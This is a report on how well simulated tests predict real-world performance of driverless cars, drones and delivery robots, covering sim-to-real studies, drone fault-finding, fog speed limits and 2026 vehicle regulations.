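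One survey covers 235 studies of automated driving, of which 179 try to narrow the gap between tests and the field and 56 only measure it. The studies focus mostly on cameras and traffic. Seven examine localization, but none as the main subject, and only three deal with communication. Three studies used chambers with artificial rain, fog or spray. The survey includes only peer-reviewed papers on driving, so it leaves out most research on drones and satellite receivers.

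### The same small car, simulated and real

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tested two kinds of driving software on a model car, using a marked indoor track with two obstacles. One was a neural network that turned camera images directly into steering and throttle commands. The other located obstacles with a lidar-like depth sensor and planned a path around them.

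Each program drove a fully simulated car, a fully real one and two hybrids. In the first hybrid, the real car moved but its software received only simulated sensor data. In the second, called mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with virtual objects added. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or off the track. The hard course had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it.

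| Software and course | All simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, mixed reality | All real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, new room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
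| Depth sensor, new room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

For the camera software, the simulator overpredicted failure on the hard course and underpredicted it in the new room, so a developer couldn't correct it by adding a fixed percentage to every failure rate. The simulator was right every time on the easy course, so a team that checked it only there would have trusted it.

Using a real car did not make up for inaccurate simulated images on the camera software's hard course. The car's path strayed up to 3.55 metres from the real-world path, compared with 3.25 metres in pure simulation and 0.30 metres in mixed reality.

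The study made few runs. Chance alone would rarely produce 5 failures out of 5 against none, but it would produce a difference as large as 4 of 8 against none about 8% of the time. The "real" runs also took place indoors, with motion-capture cameras supplying the car's position to the depth-sensor software, so the study did not test what happens when localization goes wrong.

### Six sources of the gap

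#### Sensor models

Lambertenghi and colleagues investigated why the depth-sensor software failed on the hard course by bypassing the sensor and giving the planner the obstacles' true positions. The real car then completed all eight runs, which showed that the failures had come from perception. The simulator had missed them because its depth data was too clean.

Simulated fog can make a test too easy if it leaves out effects such as condensation on the lens. Suppose a camera needs 15% of an object's normal contrast to detect it. In uniform fog with 25-metre visibility, a bollard 12 metres away keeps 24%, so the simulated robot detects it. If condensation on the real lens halves that contrast to 12%, the real robot misses the bollard. A crude model can also make a test too hard. A simulated lidar that records one echo per pulse may miss a wall behind fog, while a real one that records several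 would detect it.

#### Vehicle dynamics

The simulated model car turned equally tightly in both directions, with an average radius of 0.98 metres. The real car needed 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 metres to the left, so a left turn around an obstacle could succeed in simulation but end in a collision on the track. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that the simulator was calibrated only on right turns. Chur and colleagues list friction and material deformation among the effects that robot simulators reproduce poorly, and both affect how a loaded delivery robot climbs a wet kerb.

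#### Radio propagation

An engineer can hold the interference at one strength in a cable test, but on a street the strength changes as the robot moves and buildings and vehicles shade the antenna. In the 2018 trial near Trondheim, the partly shaded receiver reported wildly wrong positions instead of stopping. A laboratory test with steady, strong jamming might show only a clean loss of signal, which the robot's fallback handles well. Conversely, a receiver that fails on the bench may keep working behind a building that blocks the jammer.

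#### Timing and hardware

Russell Bernal, Petterson and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations*, tested a system in which one drone detects a person and sends the coordinates to another, which turns to look. It worked repeatedly in hardware-in-the-loop tests, which connect the drones' real onboard computers to a simulated flight. Outdoors, message delays differed and some messages were lost, so the team had to change the receiving software.

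Small delays matter most when a system barely passes a test. If a robot moving at 5 metres per second stops 40 centimetres short of a pedestrian in simulation, an extra tenth of a second of delay before braking in the real electronics is enough to cause a collision.

#### Human behaviour

A simulated pedestrian who follows a fixed path will walk into a robot that has stopped slightly too far forward. A real person would step around it, so the collision is a false alarm. The fixed path can also hide a deadlock, because a real pedestrian might politely wait for the robot while the robot waits for the pedestrian. Similarly, a simulation in which staff always answered within seconds would never have revealed the queue for assistance that stranded Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

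#### Interactions nobody modelled

The forest drone described earlier swerved to avoid leaves that its own propellers had blown into the air. It would still have passed a test in a simulator with accurate trees, a good lidar model and realistic propellers, because nobody had modeled the effect of the propellers' airflow on the leaves. Adding detail to the existing models can't supply a missing interaction between them. Engineers usually discover such interactions in a field test and then add them to the simulator.

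### Drone failures that simulation found first

Simulation can also expose faults that years of flying miss. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal et al., 2026) describes SaFUZZ, a program that searches for moments when a drone mishandles a change of control. The researchers used it on Drone Response, a search-and-rescue system their group had been developing for eight years.

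SaFUZZ starts a simulated mission and waits until the drone reaches a chosen stage, such as takeoff. After a set delay, it sends a command, for example a pilot's request for manual control. It can also add wind, compass interference or satellite positioning errors. It then uses a set of rules to check whether the drone responded correctly.

The program ran 11,160 tests in 248 hours, and 77 ended in failure. The researchers reduced these to 11 distinct failures and reviewed them with the system's lead software architect. Three were false alarms caused by a gap in the rules, and one was an autopilot fault unrelated to the change of control. The other seven were the kind of failure the researchers were looking for. The developers had found only one of those seven over 18 months, despite hundreds of real flights.

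The team then tried to reproduce six of the seven on a physical drone with six rotors. They left out a failure caused by noisy satellite positions because they couldn't control that noise outdoors. Four of the six appeared:

- The drone ignored a command to land while it was hovering, and flew on to its next waypoint.
- It ignored a pilot's request for manual control during takeoff.
- It ignored a command to return home during takeoff.
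- It switched rapidly between landing and flying when software control resumed during a landing. The pilot had to step in to prevent a crash.

The two that did not appear both involved a geofence, a virtual boundary that triggers a response when the drone crosses it. In one, the simulated drone crossed the boundary, automatically started to fly home, and didn't respond to the pilot's request for manual control until it had landed. In the other, the boundary was set to produce only a warning, and the simulated drone never responded to the request. In both cases, the real drone gave the pilot manual control as intended.

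Chambers and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the simulated and field results to the simulator's crude geofence. The real geofence did behave differently, responding inconsistently and often earlier than expected. But timing could also explain the mismatch. In simulation, a computer sent each command after a delay set in milliseconds, while outdoors one person watched a screen and told the pilot when to flip the switch.

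At least one of the other failures depended on timing. When SaFUZZ repeated the request for manual control during takeoff, the drone ignored it in all 20 runs with a delay of up to a second, in 65% of runs with a delay of one to five seconds, and in none with a longer delay. If the geofence failures depend on timing in a similar way, a pilot who was a second or two late might not have triggered them. The team designed one field test per failure, which is too few to decide between the two explanations.

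The four-of-six result measures only how often the failures the simulator predicted were real, and with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 22% to 96%. To estimate how many failures the simulator missed, the team would have to fly a random sample of the missions that the drone passed in simulation.

### From billionths of a metre to 10 metres

Russell Bernal and colleagues followed a single function from software to the field. Their drone locates a person by drawing a line from its camera through the person's position in the image and calculating where that line meets a stored terrain model.

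In a sample software test, the calculated point matched the correct one to within a few billionths of a metre. The team then flew two drones over a farm in Michigan. When the drones aimed their cameras at chosen points, the horizontal error averaged about 1.5 metres and reached 4.2 metres. When they located a person, the error exceeded 10 metres in some tests over a small gully, where the visible satellites were poorly placed. In those tests the drone also flew to the left of its intended position and almost hit the trees.

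The software calculated correctly in both places, but the software test had given it the exact position and altitude of the drone. Outdoors, one drone on the same field on the same day put the ground at 270, 272 and 280 metres above sea level, while the terrain model gave 274 to 275. If the altitude is wrong by *h* and the camera points down at an angle *θ* below the horizon, the calculated position on level ground is wrong by

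*h* / tan *θ*

An altitude error of 5 metres causes a position error of 5 metres when the camera points 45° below the horizontal, but 14 metres at 20°. A rescuer might not notice the smaller error, but the larger one could put the person's reported position on the wrong side of a stream.

A software test can check this formula in a second, but only a field test could have shown that the altitude would be wrong by 5 metres. After measuring that error, the team can add it to the simulator and test every camera angle without flying.

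### What the laboratory does better

Field tests are poor at isolating causes. SaFUZZ's repeated runs showed that the drone failed to respond to requests for manual control only during the first part of takeoff, before the autopilot switched to the mode in which software steers the drone. The developers had not known this. In a field test, with wind and a person operating the switch by hand, the same fault would have looked random.

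Simulated tests also start from the same state each time. SaFUZZ rebuilt its entire virtual environment after every mission so that one failure couldn't affect the next test. But Lambertenghi and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that some simulators give different results for repeated runs with the same settings, which an engineer could mistake for a change in the robot.

Some tests are too dangerous or disruptive to run in the field. Chambers and colleagues did not test the autopilot fault in flight because it could have caused a crash. *MIXED-SENSE* (Pant, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives downtown Chicago as an example of a place where a spoofing experiment would be impractical, because it would disrupt aircraft, cars and other users of satellite navigation.

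The most obvious advantage of simulation is that it saves time and labor. SaFUZZ needed about 80 seconds of computer time per test on one machine. Each physical test took two people, and 11,160 such tests would have taken more than 230 eight-hour days, assuming 10 minutes per flight. Chur and colleagues add that simulation lets a team automatically repeat old tests after a software change, which few teams have the resources to do in the field.

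### Hybrid tests

#### Real hardware and virtual hazards

A hybrid test replaces some simulated parts with real ones, as hardware-in-the-loop tests do with electronics. In the terrain study, these tests let the team check that the camera mount physically turned to the commanded angle before going to the farm. The tests missed the lost messages because the bench did not reproduce the delays that occurred outdoors, so the parts that remain simulated limit how realistic a hybrid test can be.

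Testers can also put a real vehicle on an empty track and add virtual hazards. The car physically brakes on real asphalt, and nobody gets hurt if it fails to stop for a virtual child. Of the 179 studies in the survey that try to narrow the gap, 28 linked a real vehicle on a road or track to a simulation and 21 used mixed reality; some did both.

Mixed reality worked best in the model-car study. It matched the real car's failure count in every row of the table, and with the depth sensor the collisions happened at the same obstacle. When the real car received only simulated sensor data, it hit a different obstacle, which a comparison of failure rates alone would not have shown.

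The method would need changes for fog. In 50-metre visibility, a virtual pedestrian pasted into the camera image at full contrast, as if 40 metres away, would have about 11 times the contrast of a real one at that distance. In the depth data, the mixing software keeps the nearer of the real and virtual distances at each pixel, so a virtual pedestrian would show up wherever fog had left the real sensor with no reading. Testers would have to weaken the virtual object as much as the fog would weaken a real one at that moment, which would require measuring visibility continuously.

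#### Emulated satellite navigation

Pant and colleagues flew a real drone in a motion-capture hall at Purdue University, about 1,860 square metres and 9 metres high, where sixty cameras tracked its movement. A computer placed the drone in a virtual city, calculated what a satellite receiver would report there, including the effect of reflections from buildings, and sent the result to the autopilot. The drone flew with its real motors and vibrations while its software processed positions in the virtual city.

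An emulated position reached the drone 27 milliseconds after the movement it described, whereas a typical receiver takes about 100. The autopilot corrects for a 100-millisecond delay, so at 5 metres per second the mismatch would have caused an error of 37 centimetres. The researchers therefore added a delay of 73 milliseconds. Adding a delay works only if the emulator is faster than the sensor it replaces.

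They then emulated meaconing. The drone drifted off course and crashed without triggering its fault monitoring. In a second demonstration, the software also received positions from external cameras, and the drone corrected its path after detecting the attack. The experiment covers everything from the autopilot onwards but leaves out the receiver and antenna, as does switching off the satellite input in software. The drone was therefore never exposed to the erratic positions that jammed receivers can produce.

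#### Replay of recorded interference

Developers can put the receiver back into the test by replaying recorded interference to it in a laboratory, much as they replay signals recorded on city streets.

Good recordings of GNSS interference are hard to get because few people are allowed to broadcast it. ESA's *Testnor GNSS Interference Service* (2026) describes a two-year Norwegian project, begun on 1 September 2026, that aims to supply them. Testnor, the company in charge, plans to record at Jammertest, build a library of documented signals and offer laboratory replay. Customers would not have to travel to Norway or obtain their own permits. The description contains only plans, so it is too early to say how closely a replayed attack will match the original.

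The recorder has to capture a jammer's signal and the far weaker satellite signals at the same time. If it distorts the jamming signal or loses the satellite signals, the replay won't match the test at Andøya. A recording from a single antenna also doesn't preserve the directions of the signals, which some antennas use to block interference.

### Deciding when a simulated result is good enough

No simulator is accurate enough for everything, so the useful question is whether it is accurate enough for one decision. The 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues recommends naming that decision first and then comparing matched simulated and physical runs. For the delivery robot, a developer could proceed as follows:

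1. State the decision and the largest error it can tolerate. A simulator used to look for failures can raise many false alarms, because engineers will check each one. A simulator that replaces a final safety test can't give much false confidence.
2. Set the range of conditions, such as visibility from 25 to 100 metres, speeds up to 5 metres per second, a dry lens and one model of lidar.
3. Make matched runs across that range, with the same software, layout and pass rule in simulation and in the field. Include conditions in which the robot only just passes, because small errors change the result there.
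4. Keep these runs separate from the ones that engineers used to tune the simulator. Otherwise the comparison shows only that they tuned it well.
5. Report every combination of pass and fail, and the measured errors behind them.
6. Repeat some of the matched runs whenever the robot, its sensors or the simulator changes.

Suppose the developer makes 60 matched runs, with these invented results:

| | Passed in the field | Failed in the field |
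|---|---|---|
| Passed in simulation | 44 | 3 |
| Failed in simulation | 5 | 8 |

The simulator and the field tests agree in 52 of 60 runs, or 87%. Because the robot passed 49 of the field runs, a simulator that always reported a pass would agree in 82%. More importantly, 3 of the 47 simulated passes, or 6%, failed in the field, and with a sample this small, the true share could be as high as 16%. That error rate may be acceptable for choosing which runs to do next in the field, but not for skipping the field tests.

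These shares also depend on the mix of conditions. If the developer chose mostly difficult runs, a simulated pass on an ordinary street is probably more trustworthy than the table suggests.

Measured errors allow a more precise rule than pass or fail. Suppose the simulated robot detects pedestrians 1.5 metres too early on average, and the error varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The robot needs 9 metres to stop. To allow for the average error and two standard deviations of variation, the developer should require detection in simulation at

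9 + 1.5 + 2 × 1 = 12.5 metres

A simulated detection at 11 metres shouldn't count as a pass, even though it would look like a comfortable one. If the developer only wants to know which of two software versions detects pedestrians earlier, the average error matters much less, provided it is the same for both.

Of the survey's 235 studies, 61 used measurements from more than one of four groups (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes), including three that used all four. Measuring several things doesn't by itself show that an error in one caused a change in another, and the survey's data don't show how many studies trace a simulator's error through to its effect on a test result. Unless developers check that link, they can't tell whether better-looking simulated fog makes the robot's simulated braking more accurate.

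Extra simulated runs can't replace runs matched to field tests. Running the same simulator 10,000 times gives a precise estimate of what happens in that simulator, but it doesn't remove any modelling error. Agreement between two simulators doesn't show that either matches the field, since both may use the same simplified model of fog.

Some conditions allow no matched runs. For example, nobody can legally spoof satellite navigation in a crowded city centre to check a simulator. The developer can check the parts separately, for example by comparing simulated reflections with recordings from that street, and the receiver's simulated response with its behaviour at Andøya. Those checks don't cover how the parts affect each other, so the developer should treat a simulated pass with spoofing, city reflections and thick fog combined as an untested prediction.

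## From test results to permission to deploy

The developer, a public authority or both decide whether a vehicle's test results are good enough for it to work among the public. They may approve the vehicle, restrict its operational design domain, ask for a repair and a new test, or refuse approval. For fog, a restriction often makes sense because sensors lose range gradually as visibility drops.

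### A speed limit for fog

A driverless car has to be able to stop within the distance at which it detects a pedestrian. If it travels at speed *v*, takes *t* seconds from detection to full braking and then slows at a constant rate *a*, it covers *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops. That distance plus a safety gap *m* must not exceed the detection distance *d*, so the highest safe speed is

*v* = *a* (√(*t*² + 2(*d* − *m*)/*a*) − *t*)

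Here *d* has to be a distance that the car almost always achieves, not its average. In an invented trial, a car approaches a dummy 93 times in 50-metre visibility and detects it from at least 25 metres away in 92 runs. This is enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that it does so at least 95% of the time. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, braking of 5 metres per second squared on a wet road and a gap of 2 metres, the highest safe speed is

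5 × (√(0.25 + 9.2) − 0.5) ≈ 12.9 metres per second, or 46 kilometres per hour

The table adds two other visibilities, also with invented detection distances.

| Visibility | Detection distance | Highest safe speed | Limit, rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 45 m | 66 km/h | 65 km/h |
| 50 m | 25 m | 46 km/h | 45 km/h |
| 25 m | 14 m | 31 km/h | 30 km/h |

When visibility falls between two tested values, the car should keep to the limit for the thicker fog. The service should stop when visibility drops below 25 metres, because there is no evidence for those conditions.

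These limits work only if the car can estimate visibility. If its estimate can be 20% too high, the true visibility may be only 25 metres when the reading is 30, so an operator enforcing a 25-metre limit should suspend the service at a reading of 30. If the car can't estimate visibility at all, an authority would have to refuse permission for foggy weather or rely on roadside instruments, which could miss a patch of fog between them.

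The one late detection needs an explanation too. A car travelling at 45 kilometres per hour that detected the dummy from 15 metres away would hit it at about 30 kilometres per hour. If a misted lens caused the delay, the developer could fit a heater and repeat the runs.

The same reasoning gives limits for lost signals. The delivery robot whose position drifts by a metre in 14 seconds of dead reckoning should reach a safe place sooner than that. For a robotaxi fleet, the limit might be the number of cars per remote assistant, since the San Francisco blackout overloaded the assistants.

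### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the two sets share technical requirements but are applied differently. Countries write the Global Technical Regulation into their own law and can let manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Under the UN Regulation, an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale, and other participating countries recognise the approval.

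UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month, but the UN Regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object and treats the regulation as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

The Global Technical Regulation doesn't bind manufacturers directly either. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, says in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that it expects each signatory to start bringing all or part of the regulation into national law. A country that decides it can't do so gives its reasons in writing.

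Both sets of rules rely on a safety case more than on fixed tests. For the car in fog, the main claim might be that it always drives slowly enough to stop for a pedestrian. That claim depends on four smaller ones: that the car detects people from the stated distance, estimates visibility accurately, slows down when it should, and finds a safe place to stop when the fog becomes too thick. The developer could support the first with chamber tests and the last with runs on a closed course.

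An assessor then looks for gaps in the argument. For example, the chamber tests may have used a dry lens. Or the car may estimate visibility with the same lidar it uses to detect people, so one fault could both shorten its detection distance and hide the problem.

According to Sidley's account of the March draft, authorities evaluate the test environments, including simulations, and may require demonstrations, audits or more tests. The overall standard, as the law firm Shoosmiths summarizes it in *UN automated driving regulation*, is that a system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Such a driver would slow down in fog, but the standard doesn't specify by how much.

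### Tests under European Union law

EU law is more specific about physical tests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers driverless cars, vans, buses and lorries that operate in a predefined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. It doesn't cover sidewalk robots or drones.

A vehicle must recognise the conditions that define its operating limits, including rain, snow, light levels, and fog or mist. When it reaches a limit, it must stop in the safest possible place, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. The manufacturer sets the operating limits, so one company might suspend its service when visibility falls to 100 metres and another at 30 metres.

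Approval cannot rest on simulation alone. The national approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of tests, including lane keeping and stopping for pedestrians. The authority also chooses the combinations of speed, target and other settings, which makes the tests harder to train for. Simulation can add evidence, particularly for situations that are hard to stage, but the manufacturer must compare the simulated results with physical tests.

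The tests must take place in different environmental conditions within the vehicle's domain. For untested conditions, the manufacturer must satisfy the authority that the vehicle remains under safe control. In principle, an authority could therefore approve a vehicle for fog after watching it drive in rain and reviewing simulations of fog. This evidence would be weak because rain and fog affect sensors so differently.

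The regulation also includes figures for emergency braking when another road user cuts in: 0.1 seconds to start braking, 0.3 seconds to reach full force, and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. In the fog example, these figures would raise the limit at 50-metre visibility from 46 to about 55 kilometres per hour. A developer should check that the car brakes that well on a wet road and recognises a pedestrian that quickly before using them.

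The authority checks critical situations such as a communication fault or the absence of the remote operator. The manufacturer must also explain what the vehicle does when its request for help fails. The tests should confirm that vehicles don't block lanes by stopping too often, but a track test of one vehicle can't reveal a queue like the one in San Francisco.

The regulation treats hostile interference mainly as a cyber security issue. Vehicles must be protected under UN Regulation No 155, which lists false satellite-navigation messages as a threat. Manufacturers have to analyse and manage such threats, but they don't have to test vehicles on a live-interference range. Interference could also corrupt the evidence of a safety event, because the vehicle uses GPS to record where each event happened.

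A footnote suggests a target of no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence from driving hours alone, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death, which would take 1,500 vehicles five and a half years at 10 hours a day. Manufacturers may use other measures, and in practice they have to combine tests with an argument for why the results apply elsewhere.

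Since 2022, EU rules have capped approval for each type of driverless vehicle at 1,500 registrations a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds technical requirements for automated valet parking, so that authorities can lift this cap for cars that park themselves. These cars may not exceed 30 kilometres per hour. The manufacturer must specify the smallest road user the car can detect, the distance at which the car reacts and the matching maximum speed, much as in the fog calculation.

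The amendment also covers position errors. If poor localization makes a car briefly appear to have left its permitted area, the car may continue once it confirms that it is still inside. This prevents needless stops, but a false position inside the car park would never trigger the check.

### Britain, the United States and military weapons

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally. The Act requires safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to improve road safety overall. It sets no visibility limit and requires no jamming test, so any such requirements have to come from the principles, regulations and guidance. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

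In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government doesn't approve vehicles before sale. NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls. Most of the standards were written with human drivers in mind. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a research project on how 81 of the standards apply to new designs, including vehicles with automated driving. In October 2026, NHTSA submitted a paper to a UN working session that lists safety cases, remote assistance and driverless deployment as potential chapters, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

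California also requires its own permits. At the time of the San Francisco blackout, its Department of Motor Vehicles required companies to name conditions, such as fog or snow, in which their driverless cars couldn't operate reliably, and to certify that the cars would not drive themselves outside their stated domain. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that the department was then drafting rules on how responsive remote drivers must be.

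The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapons, so it doesn't apply to an unarmed rescue robot. Its 2023 version requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt, which none of the civilian rules directly requires. Senior officials review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The Pentagon's Manual 5000.101, from 2024, covers operational testing of autonomous and AI-enabled systems.

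| Rules | Physical test | Simulation | Safety case | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules of 2026 | Track and road tests, with more at the authority's request | Accepted if credible | Required | National authorities, under national law |
| EU 2022/1426 | Minimum set required | Accepted, but not alone | Required in substance, as a "safety concept" | National approval authority |
| Britain's 2024 Act | None prescribed in the Act | Left to later rules | Left to later rules | Government |
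| US federal standards | None for automated driving in fog or jamming | Manufacturer's choice | Not required | Manufacturer; NHTSA can investigate |
| California, late 2025 | Required, but the company chose the method | Could support the application | Not required | Department of Motor Vehicles |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Realistic operational tests | Can support physical tests | Not required by that name | Pentagon testers and senior officials |

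### Mandatory tests or market pressure

A mandatory test holds every product to the same minimum standard. If a regulator required every driverless car to stop for a pedestrian in 50-metre visibility, a buyer or a city could rely on that without reading each company's safety case. But developers would tune their cars to 50 metres, which might make them worse at handling patchy fog. The test would also need updating as sensors and attacks change. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supported the UN draft because it sets performance goals instead of prescribing solutions.

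The organisers of *Jammertest* argue that legislation has difficulty keeping up with innovation. They would like survival at their event to become a main selling point, so that buyers reject vulnerable equipment before strict regulation arrives.

The organisers estimate that participants put in €40 to €60 for every euro spent running the event. This shows that companies value the tests, but it doesn't measure how much more resilient their products become.

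Market pressure works best when buyers can compare results. Jammertest has no common pass mark, so a company could truthfully advertise that its receiver took part without mentioning that it failed. The people at risk also may not be buyers. Pedestrians can't choose the receivers in the robotaxis around them, and the ambulance crews delayed in San Francisco had no contract with Waymo.

Philip Koopman told Insurance Journal that regulators would be "derelict" if they didn't ask Waymo for evidence that its cars could handle an earthquake. He and Missy Cummings also favour requiring additional permits once a fleet passes a certain size. These permits suit failures such as the blackout, because the same car can be safe in a fleet of 50 but an obstacle in a fleet of 800.

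Extra permits would delay services that may be safer than human drivers in ordinary weather. An authority could limit this delay by restricting the cars only in conditions where there is no good evidence that they are safe, such as dense fog or a citywide power cut.

A safety case avoids some problems of a fixed test, but the company seeking approval writes it. Its quality depends on whether assessors can recognise a missing hazard, and they may have less information and experience than the developer. The European Commission requires assessors to have expertise in vehicle safety standards, but not specifically in fog or radio interference. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the UN rules a beginning rather than the technology's "definitive validation".

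Authorities can combine the approaches. A short mandatory test could check minimum requirements, a safety case could cover the rest of the domain, and an independent red team could look for failures that neither covers. China appears to be moving towards more detailed requirements. Its representative told a UN meeting that the country's regulation builds on the UN draft and adds provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

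### Publishing weaknesses

When a developer finds that false GPS signals defeat its receiver even though Galileo still works, other companies that use the same chip need to know, but publishing the finding could also help attackers. The usual compromise in computer security is to tell the manufacturer first, allow time for a repair and then publish. Vehicles may take longer to fix than websites, particularly if the repair requires a new antenna or receiver.

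The published account can leave out the details needed to repeat an attack. Other developers mainly need to know which equipment and software version were affected, what the vehicle was exposed to, how it responded, how many runs failed and whether a repair worked. The authority can see the rest in private. Under the EU rules, a manufacturer may keep its confidential safety analysis on its own premises but must let the authority's inspectors see it.

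Secrecy is harder to justify for a weakness in bad weather than for a weakness to signal interference. The delivery robot's neighbours have an obvious interest in knowing that it fails to detect people in 25-metre visibility. An opponent who read the results could wait for a foggy day, but the operator can suspend the service when fog arrives. With interference, an attacker can choose the time and place, and the operator may have no quick defence.

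Publishing even general results would help buyers. A regulator could publish the conditions under which it approved a vehicle, the number of physical tests and the restrictions it imposed, without releasing software or attack details. That would also make it easier to notice when two companies claim the same visibility limit based on very different evidence.

### Retesting after a software update

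An update can make a fog limit unsafe even if it doesn't change how the car detects objects in fog. Suppose a new planner takes longer to check its decisions, raising the car's delay before full braking from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds. The car still detects the dummy at 25 metres, but at 45 kilometres per hour it now needs 25.6 metres to stop. To stop 2 metres short of the dummy, it can travel at no more than 42 kilometres per hour.

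The EU rules require manufacturers to identify the software that matters for approval, and the vehicle's records must show which version was running when an event occurred. Manufacturers need a controlled update process under UN Regulation No 156. They must also report changes to sensors or their installation for the authority to assess, and have processes for managing wear, especially of sensors, throughout the vehicle's life.

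Even with these rules, someone still has to decide which tests to repeat. Repeating all 93 runs at each of the three visibilities would mean 279 runs of 20 minutes each, or 93 hours of testing, which is impractical after every small update.

A cheaper approach is to start by replaying sensor data from earlier foggy runs through the old and new software. If the new version detects pedestrians later, or takes longer to send the brake command, the developer should repeat the physical runs before keeping the speed limit. Replay can't show whether the car physically brakes as well as before, so a change to the brake controller needs track runs even if detection is unchanged.

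The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to undergo regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that a change hasn't damaged critical safety features. Civilian developers can do the same, but they may have to use recorded or generated signals to test for satellite interference until the next live-sky event.

A developer can release an urgent repair before finishing every test. It can release the update for clear weather, where it has enough evidence, and keep the cars out of fog until a crew has repeated the tests in fog.
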